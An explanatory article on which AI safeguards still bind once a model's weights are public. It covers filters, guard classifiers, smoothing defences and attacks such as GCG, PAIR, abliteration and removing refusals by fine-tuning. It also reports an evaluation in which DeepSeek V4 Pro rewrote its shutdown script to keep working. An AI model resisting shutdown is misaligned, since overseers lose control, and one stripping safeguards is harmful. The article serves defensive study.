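# Which AI safeguards still work once a model's weights are public

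## What changes when anyone can download the weights

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights, the numbers adjusted during training, are public, so anyone can download, run and alter it. Examples include the language models Qwen from Alibaba, Kimi from Moonshot, GLM from Z.ai and gpt-oss from OpenAI. A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, stays on machines that its developer controls, and customers use it through a chat page or an API, which lets other programs send it requests. According to the Combating Terrorism Center, a research institute at West Point, the developer of a closed model can monitor how customers use it and can change it, limit access to it or take it offline at any time, but nobody can recall a model's files once strangers have downloaded them.

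Many defences against misuse assume that the developer keeps the weights private and runs the model. Among these are input-level defences, which screen, alter or randomize inputs, or add standing instructions to them, without changing the model's weights. Whether such a defence protects anything after the weights are released depends more on who runs the computer than on how good the defence is.

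### What a release contains and how it runs

The weights make up nearly all of the download. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has roughly 120 billion of them, arranged in large tables of numbers called matrices. The download also includes a tokenizer, a fixed lookup that cuts text into short pieces (tokens) and gives each a whole number. The rest is code: a template for laying out a conversation and a short program that sets the order in which to multiply the matrices. Developers usually don't release the training recipe. Mozilla, in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe required by the standard definition of open source AI. This hinders attackers little, since they need only the downloaded files to run or alter a model.

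Suppose someone types a question. The code joins the system prompt (standing instructions from whoever runs the model), the question, and markers showing where each begins into one long string. The tokenizer turns the string into numbers. Each number picks out a list of values, and these lists pass through dozens of layers, each of which transforms them using its own weights. The intermediate values are the model's activations. The last layer produces a score z for every token in the vocabulary, and the code turns the scores into probabilities:

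p(i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

It then picks the next token of the answer, appends it to the string and repeats the calculation until it picks an end marker.

This procedure doesn't check who is asking or why unless somebody has written extra code to do so. The model also receives the system prompt, the question and the half-finished answer as a single sequence of tokens, with only markers to tell them apart.

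### The attacker who runs the model and the attacker who does not

An attacker-operator runs the downloaded model on hardware of their choice and decides what code surrounds it. That position gives them four powers.

1. They can skip the surrounding code. A wrapper is any code around the model, such as a filter, a system prompt or a smoothing procedure, and an attacker-operator can simply call the model without it.
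2. They write all the text. This covers the system prompt and also the opening words of the answer, which the model then continues as if it had generated them.
3. They can read and alter the activations while the calculation is under way, for instance to find and suppress a pattern that accompanies refusals.
4. They can change the weights and save the result as a new model.

Tampering means changing a model's weights or internal activations to alter its behaviour, so it covers the last two items. People without the skill to tamper with a model can download one that someone else has altered. *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (Michigan Public, 2026) reports that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, lists over 6,000 "abliterated" models, whose makers have edited the weights to remove the ability to refuse. In 2024 it listed about 600.

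An outside attacker knows the weights but can only send inputs to a system run by somebody else. For example, a hospital might download a public model to summarize patient records and run it on its own servers, behind its own filter and system prompt. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* lists hospitals among the organizations that download and fine-tune such models. Open weights let them use a model without sharing data with third parties, a benefit that the US government agency NTIA lists in its report on the subject. Somebody who wants another patient's record can type into the patient portal or plant text in a document that the system will later read. They can rehearse at home on an identical copy, with all four powers, but they have none of those powers on the hospital's server.

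The two positions are not permanent. Vicens reported for Reuters, in *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn*, that researchers found criminals can easily commandeer computers that run open models. An intruder who takes over the hospital's server becomes its operator. The hospital then has an ordinary computer security problem, which defences inside the model were not meant to solve.

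### The removal test

A defence constrains an attacker only if it runs in a step that the attacker can't skip or rewrite. The survey *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O’Brien and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar criterion to set its scope, excluding any safeguard that a user can trivially disable in an open-weight model, such as a filter for harmful outputs.

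| Where the defence sits | Attacker-operator | Outside attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Service: accounts, usage limits, logs, human review | Does not bind. The attacker never contacts the service. | Binds. Every request passes through it. |
| Inference code: filters, system prompt, smoothing | Does not bind. The attacker deletes it or never installs it. | Binds. The attacker has to find an input that gets past it. |
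| Weights: refusal training and similar | Runs every time, but the attacker can rewrite it. Holds only while rewriting costs more than the attacker will spend. | Binds. The attacker can study a copy but cannot edit the one in use. |
| Missing knowledge: material the model never learned | Leaves nothing to switch off. The attacker has to supply the knowledge, through text or training. | Binds. The attacker can supply knowledge only through inputs. |

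A safeguard can apply to an attacker without stopping them. If the filter on the hospital's server is bad, the outside attacker will get through by ordinary means. But better safeguards would not change the upper half of the left-hand column, because even an excellent filter gives no protection on a machine where it isn't running. The same is true of a certificate, which is a mathematical guarantee that no input change within a stated limit alters a system's decision. The certificate covers the model together with its wrapper, so it no longer holds once somebody removes the wrapper.

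The entries in the lower half of that column describe how much effort it takes to remove a safeguard, rather than giving a yes or no. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, changes the weights themselves, so its effects are present in every downloaded copy. Operators can still remove them with further training. Tamper resistance is how much effort that takes if the model is to stay useful. Casper and colleagues write that people can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data, so practical techniques can at best make the work onerous.

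### Fine-tuning and low-rank adapters

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small dataset. The computer runs an example text through the model and measures how improbable the model made each actual next token. That measure is the loss, L. It then works out how L would change if each weight w moved slightly, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers it:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

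Here η is the step size. The original training repeats this step over trillions of tokens, which makes it expensive. Fine-tuning starts from the trained model and needs a tiny fraction of the data.

Updating every weight of a large model still takes a great deal of memory, since the machine has to keep several running figures for each one. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) gets around this. It freezes each original matrix W and trains only a correction to it, which it builds as the product of two thin matrices:

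W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it holds 16 million numbers. If B is 4,000 by 10 and A is 10 by 4,000, together they hold 80,000, or 0.5% as many. The shared dimension, here 10, is the rank, and it limits how many independent directions the correction can act in. A low rank is often enough to change how a model behaves, but it works less well for teaching the model a large body of new facts. People can share the finished adapter as a small separate file or add it permanently to W.

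Most modification of downloaded models is harmless. A summer report by Hugging Face, quoted by Constellation Research, counted 151,448 models derived from Qwen alone, with roughly 180 to 210 more appearing every day. A hospital that trains its model to write discharge letters in the house style uses the same process as someone who trains away refusals, and nothing in the released files can distinguish the two uses. Some developers of closed models also sell fine-tuning as a service. Casper and colleagues note that several studies have shown these services are open to attack, but the developer receives the training data and can refuse the job.

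Fine-tuning is only one of many ways to change a model. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists others that developers should expect from downstream users: steering (altering activations), editing and pruning weights, storing them at lower precision, merging models, training a new model on the old one's output, and inserting hidden triggers. According to the framework, current off-the-shelf safeguards typically fail across this range of methods. It recommends that developers analyse a range of possible variants before release, since there is no single deployed system to analyse.

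### Why nobody can recall or patch a release

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then its main closed model. Outside evaluators found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm, and OpenAI restored the earlier version. Casper and colleagues compare this case with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that had over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face when they wrote. If that model had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and asked hosts to delete the old one. This would have made the faulty version harder to find, but people who had already downloaded it would still have had their copies. An attacker who prefers the faulty version has no reason to update.

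Because a release cannot be undone, attackers also gain an advantage over time. The developer of an open-weight model cannot change the defences in copies that people have already downloaded, but attackers can keep working on those copies with methods developed after release and with cheaper hardware. A measurement of tamper resistance made before release is therefore optimistic, because it covers only the attacks known by then.

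Besides removable safeguards and irreversible spread, Casper and colleagues identify a third difficulty: developers cannot see what happens to a model after its release. A closed developer can check who its customers are, watch for misuse and close accounts. An open model passes through many hands, often across borders, and any of them may introduce a harmful change, so it becomes hard to tell who is responsible for the result or even how widely the model is used. Casper and colleagues also stress that the lack of central control makes these models valuable, including for independent safety research. They argue that open-weight models need different safeguards from hosted ones, and that researchers have studied safeguards for open weights much less.

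### How far open models trail closed ones

Open models lag closed ones by months. The loss of their safeguards would matter less if the lag were many years. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured each major open model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score, using an index that puts old and new models on a common scale. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind Claude Fable 5.1. The lag had been 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on November 4, and it grows daily until the next strong open release. Amazon's Ergo, the best open model from the United States, was 177 days behind.

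Hugging Face's fall report, published on November 30 (Hugging Face, 2026), gives a similar range. It puts leading open models two to five months behind, according to the Chinese technology news service 凤凰网科技 (*Hugging Face报告*, 2026). The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months for the first part of 2026. The average gap on its index of model capability was 8 points, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

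These averages hide large differences between fields. In one software engineering test from the Hugging Face report, cited by 凤凰网科技, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 each solved 69% of the tasks, against 70% for Claude Fable 5 and 74% for the leading model. In a test of scientific work, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13% and GPT-6 Astra 63%, and most of the open models stayed below 10%. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, so public scores may overstate how capable open models are. All of these figures compare released models, and Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

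For assessing misuse, the figures on computer security are more useful than the averages. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, judged GLM-5.3, the strongest open model in that field, comparable to closed models from six to seven months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated the gap at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

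In spring 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview as the first model able to build sophisticated, complete software exploits by itself, and limited access so that trusted defenders could repair critical software first. Five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that GLM-5.3 had similar strong abilities. They work for Anthropic, which sells closed models and has an interest in the comparison, but there is separate evidence in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which reports that GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working exploits for roughly $1,000 each.

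Fasano and colleagues also used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The same techniques all failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Because Claude's weights are not public, this comparison only covers attacks that don't require access to the weights. Someone who has downloaded GLM-5.3 can use stronger methods. Better refusal training would have made it harder for them to get past the safeguards, but would not have stopped them.

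## Filters and classifiers placed around the model

A company that offers a model as a service usually surrounds it with a system prompt, a classifier that screens requests, another that screens answers, and some monitoring of each customer's account. Meta's guide for users of its Llama 2 model recommended checking everything that enters or leaves the model (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, *Llama Guard*, 2023). These safeguards fail the removal test because an attacker who runs the model can remove them. They are still useful, however, because honest operators of open-weight models can run them too.

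### One request through a guarded service

In the hospital example, an open-weight model runs behind a patient portal. When a patient types a question, the hospital's code puts a system prompt in front of it, such as an instruction to discuss only that patient's record. The system prompt is text, so it restrains the model only as far as training has taught the model to give it priority.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test of whether user messages could trick a model into printing a phrase that the system message forbade. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b followed the system message 91% of the time, and the smaller gpt-oss-20b did so 79% of the time. When the system message allowed the words "access granted" only under a secret condition, the scores were 78% and 64%.

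Outside attackers can sometimes persuade a model to ignore its system prompt, but an attacker who runs the model doesn't need to, because they write the system prompt. Training a model to rank the system message above the user's, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-safeguard, even helps this attacker, since their own instructions then get the highest rank.

Next, the code sends the question to an input classifier, a program that sorts texts into classes such as safe and unsafe. Llama Guard, which Inan and colleagues built at Meta, is itself a language model. It takes in a list of hazard categories and a conversation, and the first token of its answer is either "safe" or "unsafe". The probability of "unsafe" can serve as a score for a conversation x:

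s(x) = p("unsafe" | categories, x)

The hospital chooses a threshold t and blocks the question if s(x) > t. Lowering t catches more harmful questions but also blocks more harmless ones. Recall is the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags. Llama Guard 4, a later version, has a recall of 69% and a false positive rate of 11% on answers in English, according to Meta's model card as reproduced by NVIDIA. Across seven other languages, the figures are 43% and 3%.

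A false positive rate of 11% is a serious problem when most requests are harmless, because few services could turn away that many customers. If one request in a thousand is harmful and the English rates hold, then out of 100,000 requests the classifier flags 69 of the 100 harmful ones and 10,989 of the 99,900 harmless ones. That is about 160 false alarms for each harmful request caught.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes using two classifiers in sequence for fields such as biology. A small, fast classifier picks out everything that might be relevant, and a slower reasoning model then checks it against a written policy. In some launches, safety reasoning has used up to 16% of the total computing power.

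If the question passes, the code calls the main model, which may still refuse because of its refusal training. That training is the only safeguard in this process that is in the weights people download.

An output classifier then checks the answer. It can be the same guard model with a different instruction, and it needs the question for context. According to Meta's model card, an operator might want both checks because input filtering stops a bad request before the main model has done any work, while output filtering lets the model try to answer a risky question safely and blocks only unsafe answers. In some of Meta's internal tests, input filtering reduced violations more than output filtering did, but it also led to more refusals overall.

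Finally, the service logs the exchange under the patient's account. Staff or software can look for patterns across many requests, such as a series of innocent questions whose answers could together reveal something dangerous, and close the account. OpenAI sometimes runs its slow classifier in parallel with the answer, so customers don't have to wait for the classifier but the company can still step in.

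In code, filters and classifiers are added with a few instructions around a single call to the model. An attacker who runs the model themselves can write a program that makes only that call. Even if they leave a guard model running, they can stop it from blocking anything by setting its threshold to 1, which no probability can exceed.

### The safety checker in Stable Diffusion

Stable Diffusion, which makes images from written descriptions, is an early example of an open-weight model shipped with a filter. Stability AI released it in August 2022 with a safety checker meant to block explicit images. The checker had no documentation, so Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out from the code how it operated.

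The main model first makes the image. A separate model called CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions, turns the image into a list of numbers v. The checker compares v with 17 fixed lists c₁ to c₁₇, each of which stands for a forbidden concept. It measures how closely the two point in the same direction, using their cosine similarity, and blacks out the image if for any concept k

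cos(v, c_k) > t_k

Three more lists represent depictions of children. If an image is close to any of them, the checker lowers all 17 thresholds, so it blocks more images.

All 17 of the checker's concepts were sexual, so it did not filter out violence or gore. It also blocked 8 of 15 harmless pictures of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, but none when Rando and colleagues replaced his name with Joe Biden's in the request.

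Better coverage would have helped honest users, but it wouldn't have constrained an attacker running the model on their own computer. By the time the checker runs, the finished image is already in that computer's memory, and the checker can only replace it with a black one. The checker was also separate from the model. Stability AI released the model to everyone 12 days after announcing access for researchers. The developers added the checker only three days before the public release, so the model had already been working without it.

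Stability AI published the 17 concepts only as lists of numbers. The developers told Rando and colleagues that this was to spare users the explicit words. Rando and colleagues recovered 15 of the 17 exactly. They argued that hiding the concepts did harm, because people building applications couldn't tell what the checker missed and so couldn't add their own protection.

Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have since become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse, which the three special lists were meant to catch. People who modify a model for that purpose can also turn off its checker. Rando and colleagues thought removing such material from the training data would probably work much better than any output filter.

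### Guard models as separate downloads

Developers now publish guard models as standalone products. According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion weights, runs on a single graphics processor and works with both the Llama 3 and Llama 4 models. Operators download it separately from those models. They paste the hazard categories into its input as ordinary text and can rewrite them, for instance to allow the medical advice that a default category forbids.

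OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025 in two sizes, takes a whole policy written by the operator in plain language and returns a verdict with its reasoning. OpenAI tested it internally, counting an answer as correct only if it was right under all of several policies. The larger version scored 46%, compared with 33% for gpt-oss-120b, the model it came from, and 52% for OpenAI's private equivalent. OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still outperform it, and that it is too slow to check everything on a large platform.

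These products suit an operator like the hospital, which can screen questions on its own server. But an outside attacker can download the same guard model and compute attacks against it in advance. Publishing a guard model makes no difference when the attacker is the operator. OpenAI writes that developers decide "how, if at all," to use its guard model's verdicts, so a criminal running the model can ignore them.

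### What guardrails changed in a DeepSeek model

A recent test compared one open-weight model's behaviour with and without such protection. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, paid the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI to assess V4 Pro 0813, the version of its flagship model released in August 2026. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) states that DeepSeek had no part in designing or interpreting the tests, could not veto the findings and agreed the fee in advance. Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) counts 36 evaluations: 16 of capabilities, 13 of behaviour and 7 of resistance to attack.

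One of the behaviour tests gave the model a task in a work environment that contained a script for shutting it down afterwards. The model rewrote the script to avoid shutdown in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails, and in 12% with them. *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (Faisal, 2026) describes one run in which the model changed the script to print "shutdown suppressed" and carried on working.

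In the test that produced both rates, the model often recognized that it was being tested. Faisal reports signs of this in 80% of the unguarded shutdown runs, and Concordia AI itself advises caution in interpreting the results. The public summary doesn't give the number of cases, so its readers can't calculate the margin of error. The figures are better evidence that guardrails made a large difference than of how often the model would resist shutdown in ordinary work.

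Nobody attacked the model in this test. An honest company that downloads V4 Pro and runs it without a filter gets the unguarded behaviour without wanting it, and has its own reasons to add one. But an operator who intends to misuse the model may want the output that a filter blocks.

Concordia AI also tested misuse. When testers used jailbreaks, inputs designed to get around a model's refusals, and adapted them as they went, safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails raised the scores under attack by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. With guardrails on, V4 Pro was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models. That comparison is useful to customers of DeepSeek's hosted service, but it is a poor measure of the downloaded model's safety. The unguarded scores are a better measure, but they may still be too high because Concordia AI worked through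 an API and did not alter the weights, which an attacker running the model could do.

*DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) reports that the August version of V4 Pro was much safer than the April one, but that the gains depend on safeguards that skilled attackers can bypass. After an earlier test, the US research group FAR.AI called the model's built-in safeguards brittle. DeepSeek has since adopted a policy of retesting models without external guardrails before releasing their weights, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

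### The case for shipping filters anyway

Although Casper and colleagues leave external filters out of their survey, they call them potentially very valuable to release alongside an open-weight model. The argument is that a hospital, a school or a small software company doesn't want to serve harmful answers but may lack the time or skill to build a filter. If the standard download includes one and the standard code switches it on, many of these operators will keep it because removing it takes effort. Their customers then get a filtered service, and outside attackers face another barrier.

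An illustrative sum shows how much this can achieve against misuse. Let c be the share of harmful requests that a filter catches where it runs, and let r be the share of all harmful requests that go to operators who run it. The share caught overall is

c × r

Suppose a filter catches 99% of the harmful requests it receives, but the operators who run it receive only 30% of all harmful requests. Then it catches 0.99 × 0.30 = 29.7% overall. Improving the filter to 99.9% raises the total to 29.97%. Keeping the 99% filter but persuading more operators to run it, so that they receive 60% of harmful requests, raises the total to 59.4%. Llama Guard 4, which has a recall of 69% for English, would catch 20.7% overall if its operators received 30% of harmful requests.

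r is hard to know because nobody monitors open-weight models centrally. It is probably lower than the share of ordinary traffic that filters cover, since people with harmful aims have a reason to look for operators without filters or to run the model themselves. Blocked users can also try again elsewhere. In the first example, the filter blocks 297 of 1,000 harmful requests. If half of those requests succeed elsewhere, the share prevented drops from 29.7% to about 15%. Users who persist are probably more dangerous on average than those who give up, so the share of harm prevented may be smaller still.

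The two factors also affect each other. Operators are more likely to switch off a strict filter, which catches more but annoys customers with false alarms, or a slow one, which adds to the computing bill. A developer that wants its filter to do the most good overall may therefore prefer one that is cheap to run and rarely flags harmless requests, even if it misses some harmful ones.

Hosting companies offer the best chance of raising r. Large models need expensive hardware, so many customers rent access from a cloud company that runs the model for them. A government or developer can ask a few such companies to run filters much more easily than it can reach everyone who has downloaded the weights. PointGuard AI's *DeepSeek with & without Azure Guardrails* reports that DeepSeek-R1, hosted on Microsoft's Azure cloud service, failed 5% of jailbreak tests with Azure's content filters on, compared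 with about 37% without them. With the filters on, the model still failed very often in other critical areas. PointGuard AI sells security testing, so it has an interest in finding such gaps.

### Building the filter into the weights

Because operators can leave out a separate filter, a developer might try to make it part of the model. The crude way is to merge the guard model and the main model into a single file, so that one calculation produces both an answer and a verdict, and replaces the answer with a refusal when the verdict is bad. This gains little, because the verdict is still an intermediate value on the attacker's own machine, where they can overwrite it. Finding where to overwrite it takes more work than deleting a separate filter, but one person can do it and publish the altered file for everyone else.

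A developer can instead train the main model to make the judgement itself. OpenAI does this with its main reasoning models, which learn its safety policies directly. An attacker running such a model has no separate filter or classifier to remove, and has to suppress the model's refusals in its activations or train them away.

The larger gain may be among honest operators, who get the safeguard without installing anything. Suppose a safeguard in the weights catches only 60% of harmful requests where it is active, and half of all harmful requests go to operators who leave it in place. It then catches 30% of the total, slightly more than the 99% filter in the earlier example.

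Building the judgement into the model also makes it slower to change. An operator can edit a separate guard model's policy in minutes, but changing what a model has learned means training it again. OpenAI keeps separate classifiers around its own models partly for this reason, and partly because a second check can catch what the first one misses.

For image models, *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models* (2024) lists concept erasing as a countermeasure distinct from safety filters. A filter hides a forbidden image after the model has made it, while concept erasing changes the weights so that the model can no longer make the image properly. As with trained refusals, enough fine-tuning can undo concept erasing, so its advantage over a separate filter is the work an attacker must put into that fine-tuning.

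## Randomized smoothing and other changes to the input

Some input-level defences alter the user's question before passing it to the model, whereas a filter leaves it unchanged. These defences add noise to the question, delete parts of it or reword it, and many do this several times and compare the results. Researchers built them mainly against attacks in which a computer searches for a change to the input that flips a model's decision. Some come with a certificate, which is a stronger assurance than a filter's test scores.

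### Smoothing an image classifier

Randomized smoothing was first developed for programs that label images. Such a program can label a photograph correctly, then get it wrong after changes too faint for a person to see. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved exactly how much protection random noise gives against these changes (*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, 2019).

Call the original classifier f, the base model. The smoothed classifier g makes many copies of an image x, adds random noise to every pixel of each copy, runs f on all of them and returns the most common answer:

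g(x) = the class c with the largest P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

The noise ε is Gaussian, meaning that it follows a bell curve, and σ sets its typical size. Suppose f gives its most common answer on a share pA of the noisy copies and the runner-up on a share pB. Then no alteration of the image smaller than R can change g's answer, where

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the bell curve. It gives 0 for a probability of 0.5, about 1.28 for 0.9 and about −1.28 for 0.1. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to them.

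If σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, then R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64. An attacker could reach that limit by changing one pixel value by 64% of its range, or a thousand pixel values by 2% each.

The proof works by asking what an alteration does to the vote. Altering the image by δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. If the noise is large compared with the shift, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so most of the vote has to stay the same. Cohen and colleagues worked out which f would suffer most from the shift. With two classes, even that f still gives the original answer on a share of the copies equal to

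Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ)

In the example, at worst, an alteration of size 0.3 lowers the original answer's share from 90% to 75%, and one of size 0.64 lowers it to 50%, a tied vote. These limits hold for every possible f, however it works inside. The radius is also exact, because for any larger alteration there is some f with the same vote shares for which g changes its answer.

The guarantee reduces accuracy and requires more computing time. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, one smoothed classifier labelled 67% of images correctly, and 49% correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.5. Certifying larger radii takes more noise, which hides more of the picture. With enough noise to certify a radius of 3, accuracy on unaltered images fell to 44%, and only 12% of images were labelled correctly with a certified radius that large.

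Nobody can calculate the vote shares exactly, so the operator estimates them by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies to certify an image, which took 110 seconds and left at most a 0.1% chance that the stated radius was wrong. Getting an answer without a radius took 100 copies and 0.15 seconds, but g abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close to call with so few copies.

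### Voting over altered prompts

Gaussian noise can't be added directly to text, because there is nothing halfway between one word and the next. In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) used random typing errors instead. Their main target was GCG, an automated attack that searches for a string of apparently meaningless characters to add to the end of a harmful request so that the model complies. They found that changing a random 10% of a string's characters could cut the attack's success rate to below 1%.

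The SmoothLLM paper describes its method as a wrapper around any language model. The wrapper makes N copies of the prompt, changes a set percentage of the characters in each, and gets the model's answer to every copy. A separate judge marks each answer as harmful or harmless, and the wrapper returns an answer from the majority.

Without a defence, GCG succeeded 98% of the time against Vicuna, an early open-weight chat model, and 51% against Llama 2. With more than six copies of the prompt, each with some characters randomly replaced, the success rate fell below 1% for both models. With two copies, it fell to about 14% for Vicuna and 3% for Llama 2.

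Randomized smoothing with N copies of each prompt requires the model to generate N answers, even when the prompt is harmless. The changed characters also reduce the model's accuracy on harmless prompts. On a test of everyday physical reasoning, Llama 2's score fell from 76.7% to 70.3% when it was given 20 copies of each question, each with 5% of its characters changed.

SmoothLLM did less well against PAIR, an attack in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request in ordinary prose. It cut PAIR's success rate by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5, but only by half on Vicuna and GPT-4. A persuasive paragraph doesn't depend on an exact string of characters, so it usually still works after a few of them are changed.

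Robey and colleagues also give SmoothLLM a certificate. It applies to strings that are "k-unstable", meaning that they stop working once k or more of their characters have changed. From k, the lengths of the prompt and the string, and the amount of noise, one can calculate α, the chance that a single altered copy fails to produce a harmful answer. The chance that the defence wins the vote is then

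Σ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed over t from N/2 (rounded up) to N

With ten copies and α = 0.8, the defence succeeds 99.4% of the time. If the string is harder to disrupt and α is 0.4, the defence succeeds 37% of the time, which is lower than α, so voting helps the attacker.

SmoothLLM's guarantee is weaker than the one for images. Cohen and colleagues' radius covers every alteration up to a given size, but SmoothLLM's formula covers only k-unstable strings, and the attacker chooses the string.

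In *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025) tested the assumption on Llama 2 and Vicuna and concluded that it rarely holds. The attacks' success rate declined gradually as more characters changed, and it did not drop to zero. One fitted curve for Llama 2 gives a success rate of 9.7% after ten changed characters and levels off at 4.3%.

They replaced the assumption with a looser one: after k or more changes, a string still works with probability at most ε. In their worked example, an organization wants to stop 95% of GCG-style attacks and accepts an ε of 5%, which leads to k = 6 and ten copies. The looser assumption is more realistic, but the organization has to estimate ε from attacks it already knows. The analysis also assumes that the attacker does not tailor the string to the defence.

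Another response to SmoothLLM's weaknesses was to change the kind of noise. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) describes a version that rewrites the prompt in ways that keep its meaning, such as paraphrasing, and takes a vote over the model's responses. The model therefore always reads proper sentences. Of the defences compared in tests on three models and three attacks, this one best balanced robustness with ordinary performance.

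### Deleting tokens and filtering what is left

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, found a way to certify a filter without assuming anything about the attacker's string. They trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to sort prompts into safe and harmful. It recognized all 120 harmful requests in their test, but labelled every request as safe once they added 20-token strings computed against the filter with a version of GCG.

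Erase-and-check runs a filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on. If the filter flags any version, the system blocks the prompt. Guarding against strings of up to 20 tokens added to the end of a prompt takes 21 filter calls, one for the full prompt and one for each of the 20 shortened versions.

If the attacker has added no more than 20 tokens to the end of a harmful request, one of the shortened versions that the filter checks is the original request. Erase-and-check therefore catches at least as large a share of attacked requests as the filter catches of unattacked ones. In tests by Kumar and colleagues, the share of unattacked harmful requests caught was 100% with DistilBERT as the filter and 92% with Llama 2.

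A majority vote over the same versions would do much worse. Kumar and colleagues show that with up to d deletions it could certify strings of at most d/2 tokens, because more than half of the versions would have to look harmful, while erase-and-check needs only one. Erase-and-check can use this stricter rule because attackers have little reason to make harmless requests look harmful, so the guarantee only has to cover harmful requests being mistaken for harmless ones.

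More calls mean more chances of a false alarm. If each call had an independent 1% chance of flagging a harmless text, 21 calls would block 19% of harmless prompts. In practice, the false alarms often occur on the same prompts. With up to 20 deletions, erase-and-check wrongly blocked about 3% of harmless prompts with Llama 2 and 2% with DistilBERT.

The number of calls depends heavily on where the attacker may add tokens. The harmful requests in the test set average 16 tokens, so a typical request with a 20-token string attached is 36 tokens long.

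| Where the attacker may add up to 20 tokens | Filter calls for a 36-token prompt |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 531 |
| Scattered anywhere | about 55 billion |

Even with the small DistilBERT filter, guarding against just six scattered tokens took an average of 28 seconds per prompt. For the simplest case, where the adversarial string comes at the end, Kumar and colleagues also tried checking only a random 30% of the shortened versions. This caught over 90% of attacked prompts in less than 0.03 seconds each, but without the guarantee that comes from checking every version.

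### Perplexity checks and paraphrasing

Some simpler defences have no certificate at all. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested several of them against GCG. One was a limit on perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text:

log(perplexity) = −(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here n is the number of tokens, and p is the probability the model assigned to each token given the tokens before it. GCG's strings score far higher than ordinary sentences. Jain and colleagues set the limit at the highest score of any plainly worded request in a collection of harmful ones. With that limit, the check caught at least 99% of the prompts with GCG strings on each of five models. It requires only one extra pass over the prompt.

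The perplexity check flagged about 6% of ordinary instructions, or 9% when it scored the text in short stretches. Every plainly worded harmful request in the collection passed because of how the limit was set. A perplexity check detects gibberish, so it doesn't detect harmful questions written in good English.

In paraphrasing, a second model rewords the prompt before the main model reads it. This cut GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 79% to 5%, the same rate as for harmful requests without the attack string. On Alpaca, another early open model, the rate only fell from 96% to 88%, because Alpaca complied with 95% of harmful requests even without the string. Paraphrasing removes the string but still relies on the main model to refuse the request. It also requires an extra model call per question, and it lowered the quality of answers to ordinary instructions by 10% to 15%.

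A gentler method keeps the words but randomly splits them into unusual tokens. On Vicuna, it lowered the success rate of GCG attacks from 79% to 52%. But it raised the success rate of plain harmful requests from 6% to 11%, apparently because the model refused less reliably when the text was split oddly.

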